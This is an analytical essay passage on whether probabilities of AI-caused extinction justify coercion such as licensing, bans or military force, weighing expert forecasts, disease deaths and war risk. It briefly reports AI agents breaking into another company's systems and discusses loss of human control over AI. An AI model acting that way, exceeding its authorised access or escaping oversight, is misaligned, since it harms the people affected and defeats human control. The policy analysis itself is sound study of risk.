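
Slower AI progress could also mean more deaths from disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, which asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

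That's a difference of 1.15 million deaths in a single year, so we can't compare it directly with the 33 million. If the gap grows steadily from zero in 2030, slow progress leads to about 11.5 million extra deaths by 2050, and the net saving drops to just under 22 million. If the gap then stays the same until 2100, the total reaches 69 million extra deaths. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 differs by eight percentage points, which is at least 66 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, the extra deaths from three diseases are enough to cancel the benefit of slowing down, unless the typical catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

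These assumptions are rough. Death rates in the slow future would probably keep falling after 2050, so the gap should shrink. Many of the forecasters also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the key factor in the near term, because most deaths from these diseases occur where people are poor and clinics are bad. But the estimate covers only three diseases and leaves out many others. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

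For someone with 40 years left to live, an extra 8% chance of being killed at once would shorten her expected life by about three years. She might well accept that risk if she expected rapid progress to add the full ten years to her life. People who are middle-aged today would gain much less than ten years and would still bear the risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious answer by asking what an imaginary planner who wanted the best for everyone would do. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might forgo transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be brought down to zero. The result reverses only if extra wealth can make people happier without limit. The LEAP panel expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat even with rapid progress, which is a reason to doubt that enormous wealth would be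 worth a large risk.

I don't think a deontologist can discount the disease deaths very much on the grounds that the government would only be failing to save the patients, not killing them. A government that bans a line of medical research stops other people from saving the patients, which is closer to holding back a lifeguard than to not attempting a rescue yourself.

#### When the measure might fail

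So far we have assumed that the measure works. If it fails completely, AI progresses rapidly anyway, and the cures arrive along with the danger. The expected benefit and the expected loss of cures are therefore both proportional to the chance of success. The risk of war is not, because a failed blockade or air strike can start a war as easily as a successful one.

The table shows the net number of lives saved by 2050, in millions. It assumes that a war would kill 830 million people, the same number as the smallest catastrophe in the forecast. Each percentage point of added war risk therefore adds 8.3 million expected deaths.

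| Chance that the measure works | No added war risk | 0.1 points added | 1 point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 20.9 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 | −6.1 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −8.1 |

A halt with a 10% chance of working is worth having if countries agree to it peacefully, but it does much more harm than good if enforcing it makes a major war one percentage point more likely. Even a halt that was certain to work would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of a major war by more than about 2.6 percentage points.

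To be justified, severe coercion must save lives on balance and also meet a threshold. At a threshold of 10 million lives, a halt with an even chance of success passes only if it hardly affects the risk of war. At 100 million, nothing in the table passes. If we assume that every catastrophe would kill everyone, a peaceful halt could meet the higher threshold with a 31% chance of working. However, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

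Repression is harder to put in the table. Under the MIRI treaty, governments would track chips and watch researchers, and a ruler could use the same powers against journalists. But in Wave 9, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected the most damage pointed to better tools for surveillance and censorship. So a halt might prevent repression or cause it, and there's no agreed way to convert either into a number of deaths. It seems best to judge repression separately, by asking who would hold the new powers and whether anyone could take them away.

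### Scenarios are not policies

The 33 million figure is based on experts' comparison of a world where AI turns out to progress slowly with one where it progresses rapidly, so even this figure does not estimate what any law would do. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the comparison "partially" identifies the risk added by faster progress.

Part of the difference is probably causal. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, and a law that slowed AI down would give them more time. But if AI is slow because the science is hard, nobody can build a superintelligence. Under a ban, the knowledge and many of the chips would still exist, and someone who cheated could catch up quickly. The risk might therefore be well above the 1% that experts gave for slow progress. It might also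 be lower, if governments that had agreed on a ban used the time to make AI safer.

The 5% starting point is also doubtful, because it applies only if progress would be rapid without a ban. Someone who starts from the experts' overall forecast of 2% by 2050 and believes that a ban would lower the risk to 1% should expect a reduction of one percentage point rather than four. That would save 8.3 million lives on average if a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in an earlier survey gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. A ban could in principle achieve more if rapid progress became more likely.

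It may also be too late for the slow scenario. LawAI describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI is only a capable assistant. A government that acted now would be trying to stop AI at its present level or push it back, and the forecasters weren't asked how dangerous that would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its AI forecasters to estimate how the risk changes if capabilities advance faster or slower than expected, and presents this as a way to study policy. It would be more useful to ask about policies directly. Forecasters could estimate the risk if the United States and China sign a treaty by 2028, the risk if they negotiate and fail, and the chance that each attempt leads to war. Their answers would still not separate the effects of a treaty from those of the circumstances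 that produce one, but they would concern a choice someone could make.

The two scenarios are almost no help in judging a reporting law, because such a law needn't slow AI down. Its benefit depends on whether inspectors learn something from the reports and whether anybody can act on it in time. If the law removed one hundredth of the four-point difference, it would save about 330,000 lives in expectation, with hardly any lost cures and no risk of war.

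## Three answers: any plausible estimate, expert consensus, or none

A reporting law that saved 330,000 lives in expectation would be easy to justify, even to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Some people would go much further and say extinction is so bad that any plausible estimate of the risk justifies using force to prevent it. Others would wait for experts to agree about the danger before using force, and a third group thinks no estimate can justify coercion.

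### Any plausible estimate

The boldest of these arguments goes like this:

1. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people.
2. Any plausible estimate of the chance that AI causes it is at least 0.01%.
3. Coercion is permissible when it saves enough lives in expectation.
4. A 0.01% chance of 8.3 billion deaths is 830,000 expected deaths, which is enough.
5. So coercion is permissible on any plausible estimate.

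The second premise is easier to defend than it sounds, at least for forecasts through 2100. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, whom people usually cite as a sceptic, put the risk of AI extinction by then at 0.38%.

The fourth premise is the weak one, because it gives no threshold for how many expected deaths justify coercion. A figure of 830,000 is enough if the threshold is 1,000 lives, but not if it is a million. Using the full figure also means assuming that the measure removes the whole risk. If it removes a hundredth of the risk, only 8,300 expected lives weigh against the coercion.

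*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a version of this argument with a higher probability. It calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and points out that we take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Its main example is the nuclear industry. Since countries don't bomb each other's nuclear power stations over poor safety, this example is a good argument for licences and inspections but a much weaker one for the force that the proposed treaty would allow.

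The best defence of the 830,000 figure is based on the risk to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between helping one randomly picked member of a large group and taking a small chance of helping all of them slightly more. If the group has *n* members and the small chance is 1 in *n*, everybody should prefer the gamble, because each has the same chance of being helped either way and would get more help from the gamble. The same reasoning applies to harms. An AI system with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. So does a faulty product that is certain to kill 830,000 people at random, and few people would object to a law against that product.

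I think this shows that the two are about equally bad for each of us, but it doesn't quite show that they justify the same coercion. The law against the product is sure to save people, while the law against the AI system will almost certainly save nobody.

#### Pascal's mugging

If small probabilities of enormous harms justify coercion, people can justify anything by inventing a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a version in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but he maximises expected value, and the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

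Pascal can't protect himself by becoming more sceptical, because the mugger can always promise more. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) illustrates this with a notation for huge numbers, in which 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The mugger can make his offer unimaginably bigger by adding one symbol, and it would be odd if that symbol made the offer unimaginably less likely to be true.

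Lobbyists on opposite sides could both use Pascal's mugging on a government. Suppose the government counts all 10⁵⁸ people who might ever live. One lobbyist says there's a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that unregulated AI will prevent them from existing, so the government must ban it. Another says there's a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that humanity will need advanced AI to survive, so the government must force companies to build it faster. Each can claim to save a billion billion lives in expectation. Both claims pass every threshold anybody has proposed, so the government would have to choose between opposite policies by comparing two invented numbers.

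A government that counts only people now alive is much less vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because no threat can involve more than 8.3 billion deaths. If it acts only on threats with at least 1,000 expected deaths, it can dismiss any that are less likely than about 1 in 8 million.

But the problem of opposite policies also arises without a mugger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 0.01% might also think there's a 0.01% chance that we'll need advanced AI to stop an engineered plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Banning AI and forcing its development would each save up to 830,000 lives in expectation. The case for either policy depends on the difference between the two risks, and when both are this small, hardly anyone could say with confidence which is larger. This seems to me a more serious objection to acting on a 0.01% estimate than the mugger is.

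#### The cost of ignoring small risks

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) use a story in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* to show that refusing to be moved by tiny probabilities has its own drawbacks. You're on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Every swap looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for an inconceivably long life with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die.

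Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications in this case. Either we should accept all the swaps, which is reckless; or we should refuse one of them, and so turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk; or each ticket is better than the last, but the final one is not better than the first. So the mugger example doesn't refute the view that we should multiply lives by probabilities, since the alternatives have unattractive implications too.

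Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with ignoring every probability below some cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.01%, a developer who runs a 0.009% risk of killing everyone counts as no less safe than one who runs a risk a thousand times smaller. Risking everyone's death also counts as no worse than risking one person's, if both risks are below the cut-off. A probability floor that applies only to coercion avoids most of these problems, because an official could still prefer to buy software from the safer developer and ask the other one to reduce the risk.

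The opposite extreme is to give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, however small the risk. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government that treats a certain number of patients in intensive care as a catastrophe that no economic gain can outweigh. Its advisers agree that, without a lockdown, the number will stay just below that threshold. Then a maverick whom nobody trusts predicts one more patient, which would be enough to reach it. Because he might be right, the government has to lock down, however large the economic loss.

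Stefánsson allows that a sharp line makes more sense for extinction than for hospital beds. But absolute priority for reducing extinction risk would let the person with the least credible estimate decide AI policy. If that person thought a ban lowered the risk by one in a trillion, and everyone else thought it had no effect, the government would have to impose the ban, even if millions of patients then died waiting for new drugs.

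#### Are the estimates tiny?

People who worry about AI can reasonably answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that their probabilities aren't tiny. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that a mugging needs very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, and that people often misapply the term to anything with high stakes. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about the chance of being dealt a straight in five-card poker, which most poker players have seen a few times.

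The mugger's story has another problem besides its low probability. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares him with a warlord who, in exchange for your pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow there is extremely unlikely but consistent with what we know about the world, and you should probably take the bet. Magic that saves people in another dimension would contradict much of what we know. Kaczmarek thinks you may ignore a possibility if it could come true only on theories you hardly believe.

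Several of the world's largest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and many of the researchers who know the technology best think they might succeed. That makes it difficult to defend putting superintelligence in the same category as magic, as some sceptics might.

This reply defends the estimates of the risk, but a coercive measure has to be justified by how much it reduces the risk. The same treaty paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If a measure lowered a 10% risk by one part in a billion, it would save less than one life in expectation. A small effect doesn't make a measure a mugging, just as it doesn't make voting one, but someone who wants to coerce people can't cite the 10% risk to make up for a tiny reduction.

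So the argument works for measures with low thresholds and real effects, which could well include a required safety report, but not for measures with thresholds of millions of lives.

### Expert consensus

For those heavier measures, people often appeal to what experts agree on:

1. A state may coerce people because of a disputed risk only when those who understand the technology broadly agree that the risk is high enough.
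2. AI experts broadly agree that it is.
3. So the state may coerce people, provided the measure would work.

The truth of the second premise depends on whether the experts are supposed to agree on a number, on a minimum, or only that the risk deserves attention.

#### A number

Experts have no agreed estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

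The contributors' views cover much of that range. Kapoor was in the writing group, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. The report contains no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it.

It does say that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control. But its evidence ends in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it's a poor guide to how experts would answer today.

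#### A minimum

Experts disagree even about whether the risk reaches a threshold such as 10%. According to the treaty paper, 38% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. On other questions in the same survey, the share was as high as 51%.

We can always find a minimum estimate that nearly everybody accepts by lowering it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had a median of 0.12%, so a minimum that even half of them accepted would have to be about that low. It could still justify some measures, but anyone who relied on it would be using the argument from any plausible estimate. The experts' agreement would add only some reassurance that the estimate is plausible.

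#### A priority

In 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leaders from Meta.

The sentence contains no probability or proposed measure. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments have responded to with measures ranging from leaflets to lockdowns. Three of its signatories kept building the systems they had warned about, so they evidently didn't think signing it committed them to a ban.

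The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a specific measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement has over 71,000 signatures. Some signatories are distinguished researchers, but members of the public could also sign, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion.

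The statement also reverses the role of consensus. In the argument above, a state may impose a ban only once experts agree that AI is dangerous. Under the statement, the ban comes first and lasts until experts agree that superintelligence is safe. Neither consensus exists, so companies could carry on under the argument but would have to stop under the statement. Whether a ban is justified now therefore depends almost entirely on which consensus we require, and surveying experts can't settle that.

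The closest evidence of expert support for slowing AI down is a more recent survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This matters more than another median P(doom) because it concerns what to do. But a bare majority isn't a consensus, and a researcher could want companies to slow down without supporting prison sentences.

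Experts seem to agree most readily that they need to know more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI as a priority. That supports requiring developers to cooperate with risk assessors. It can't support a ban, because researchers who ask for better ways to measure a risk aren't claiming to know how large it is.

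#### How climate scientists agree

People who want a consensus on AI often have climate science in mind. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about the defendant even when they are good evidence. Strict rules make the verdict more trustworthy but delay it. If Hubinger is right that AI could kill everyone within a decade, a rule that requires consensus may permit coercion only after it has stopped being useful.

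Cotra doesn't conclude that governments should drop such standards. She is very worried about AI and disagrees strongly with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her worries do.

Climate scientists also state their agreement more carefully. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%, so anyone can follow how far the evidence has moved. In 2001 it thought human influence was the likely cause of most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and by 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

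AI researchers have no such vocabulary. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano's view that there is a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. One reader might take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 30%.

The UN now has a body that could supply an expert consensus, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Space Daily reports that the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's job as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned in July that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

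Even a very good panel might not agree on a P(doom). Climate scientists can measure warming as it happens, and they have well-tested physics to explain it. They are much less sure about abrupt changes that nobody has observed. In 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that the main system of Atlantic currents wouldn't collapse before 2100. Nobody has observed extinction by AI either, and there is less theory to help estimate its probability.

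Governments also didn't wait for the strongest form of consensus. They adopted binding emissions targets for rich countries at Kyoto in 1997, when the IPCC had said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. They chose fairly mild measures on moderate evidence, which seems sensible. So some coercion can be justified without consensus, but consensus alone wouldn't justify severe coercion. Even if every expert agreed that the risk of extinction was 25%, we'd still have to know whether a ban would work and how many lives it would have to save to be justified, and AI researchers have no special expertise on either question.

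### None

People who think no estimate justifies coercion may have quite different reasons, and an argument that answers one of them can miss the others.

#### Coercion is always wrong

An absolutist would say:

1. It is always wrong to coerce people, whatever the consequences.
2. A probability of catastrophe is a fact about consequences.
3. So no probability of catastrophe can justify coercion.

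Hardly anyone accepts the first premise as it stands, because it would rule out taxes and speed limits. It is also hard to apply under uncertainty. Barrington explains that if breaking a constraint is infinitely bad, then any act with some chance of breaking it is infinitely bad too, and almost every act has some chance. If you instead put the constraint first and use consequences only to break ties, you must always choose the act least likely to break it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan joked that such a person would have to stay "huddled in the corner", trying not to breathe too loudly.

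Barrington thinks an absolutist can avoid this by first ruling out the options that fall too far short of their duties, taking probability into account, and then choosing the remaining option with the best consequences. A government that reasoned this way would rule out a missile strike that was likely to kill innocent people, however many lives it might save. It could still require licences, unless it thought that requiring them also wronged people.

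That suggests a narrower and more attractive absolutism, which forbids killing innocent people but allows milder coercion. A threshold deontologist's best reply is that if extinction were certain, the family living beside the data centre would die anyway, so the strike would leave them no worse off. This reply is much weaker when extinction is only possible, because at a 10% risk the family would have a 90% chance of surviving if nobody bombed them.

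#### The evidence is too weak

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection leaves room for change:

1. A state may coerce people only on the strength of an estimate that meets a high evidential standard.
2. No current estimate of extinction risk meets it.
3. So no current estimate justifies coercion.

This is the strongest argument for "none", at least against a ban. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that explains its appeal. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

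But a standard this strict can prevent anyone from ever meeting it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems came up while they built a system and how it did in internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets. But if the state may not force developers to disclose anything until it has good evidence, and developers hold much of that evidence, the estimates will stay poor. Someone who takes evidence seriously should therefore be willing to exempt measures from the standard if they mainly produce evidence.

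#### Only a fair procedure can justify coercion

A third kind of objector would be unmoved even by excellent evidence:

1. What gives anyone the right to coerce others is a legitimate procedure, such as a vote in an elected legislature that courts can review.
2. A probability is not a procedure.
3. So no probability, however high, gives anyone the right to coerce others.

This explains why a person with a P(doom) of 99% isn't justified in firebombing a laboratory. It also explains why signatures and polls aren't enough to justify coercion. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the organisers of the 2025 statement, in which 64% agreed with the prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. That's a good reason for a legislature to take up the question, but respondents didn't have to decide how long an engineer who broke the prohibition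 should spend in prison.

The best reply is that a procedure isn't enough to justify coercion either. A legislature could follow every rule and still pass an unjust law, such as one that imprisons people for writing harmless software. That law would be unjust because the software is harmless. So we need the probability to judge whether a legitimate authority has good enough reason to act, even though it can't give anyone legitimate authority.

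The objection is hardest to answer for force between states, because no legislature represents both sides. The closest thing to a legitimate procedure is a vote of the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the leading developers of AI, both have a veto. A state that attacked without the Council's approval would have to claim self-defence, and a forecast is a poor basis for that claim.

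### Fifteen verdicts

We can test five probabilities of extinction by 2050 against three measures to see how much depends on the estimate. The 2% comes from the experts on the LEAP panel, though they were estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by that date rather than the chance of extinction. The 10% and 25% are close to figures Hubinger and Amodei have given, and the 95% represents the most pessimistic forecasters.

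The assumptions are rough:

| Measure | Threshold, in lives | Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 1,000 | 1% | None |
| Enforced national ban | 10 million | 10% | 1.15 million |
| Force between states | 1 billion | 20% | 10.6 million |

The ban removes a small share of the risk because it leaves other countries free to continue. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems, so a ban in either would leave the other with plenty. The deaths counted are those caused by delaying cures for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in proportion to the share of the risk removed. For force, they also include 8.3 million expected deaths from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that would kill a tenth of humanity. The calculation has no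 minimum probability below which the risk is ignored.

The next table gives the expected net number of lives each measure saves. A verdict is in bold if multiplying or dividing either the threshold or the share of the risk by ten, one at a time, would not change it. The share is capped at 100%.

| Chance of extinction | Licensing | Enforced national ban | Force between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Passes (8,300) | **Fails** (−1.1 million) | **Fails** (−10 million) |
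| 2% | **Passes** (1.7 million) | Passes (15 million) | **Fails** (23 million) |
| 10% | **Passes** (8.3 million) | Passes (82 million) | Fails (155 million) |
| 25% | **Passes** (21 million) | **Passes** (206 million) | Fails (404 million) |
| 95% | **Passes** (79 million) | **Passes** (787 million) | Passes (1.6 billion) |

Licensing meets the threshold at every risk estimate, and only at 0.01% could small changes in the assumptions reverse that result. Someone who opposes licensing has to argue that it wouldn't work, that a threshold of 1,000 lives is far too low, or that expected lives are the wrong thing to count.

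The estimate matters most for the ban. The ban passes at 2% and 10%, but would fail at both if the threshold were 100 million. Experts also disagree within this range, so better evidence about the risk would be very useful to a legislature considering a ban.

Force meets the threshold only at the 95% estimate of extinction risk. Even then, it fails if an attack removes 2% of the risk instead of 20%, which could easily happen if the other side rebuilds. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10 billion lives, would rule out force entirely, because fewer people than that are alive.

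The verdicts in bold also hold if the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, but not all of them hold under a probability floor. If a measure had to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, licensing would fail at 2%, because it lowers the risk by only 0.02 points. The ban would still pass, because it lowers the risk by 0.2 points. The government could then imprison developers for building advanced AI but couldn't require them to apply for a licence. Any floor should probably be lower for milder measures.

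All the figures hold only if the measures lower the risk. If the measures raise it, the expected loss of life is greatest on pessimistic estimates. A ban that made the risk a tenth larger would add 83,000 expected deaths if the risk started at 0.01%, and about 208 million if it started at 25%.
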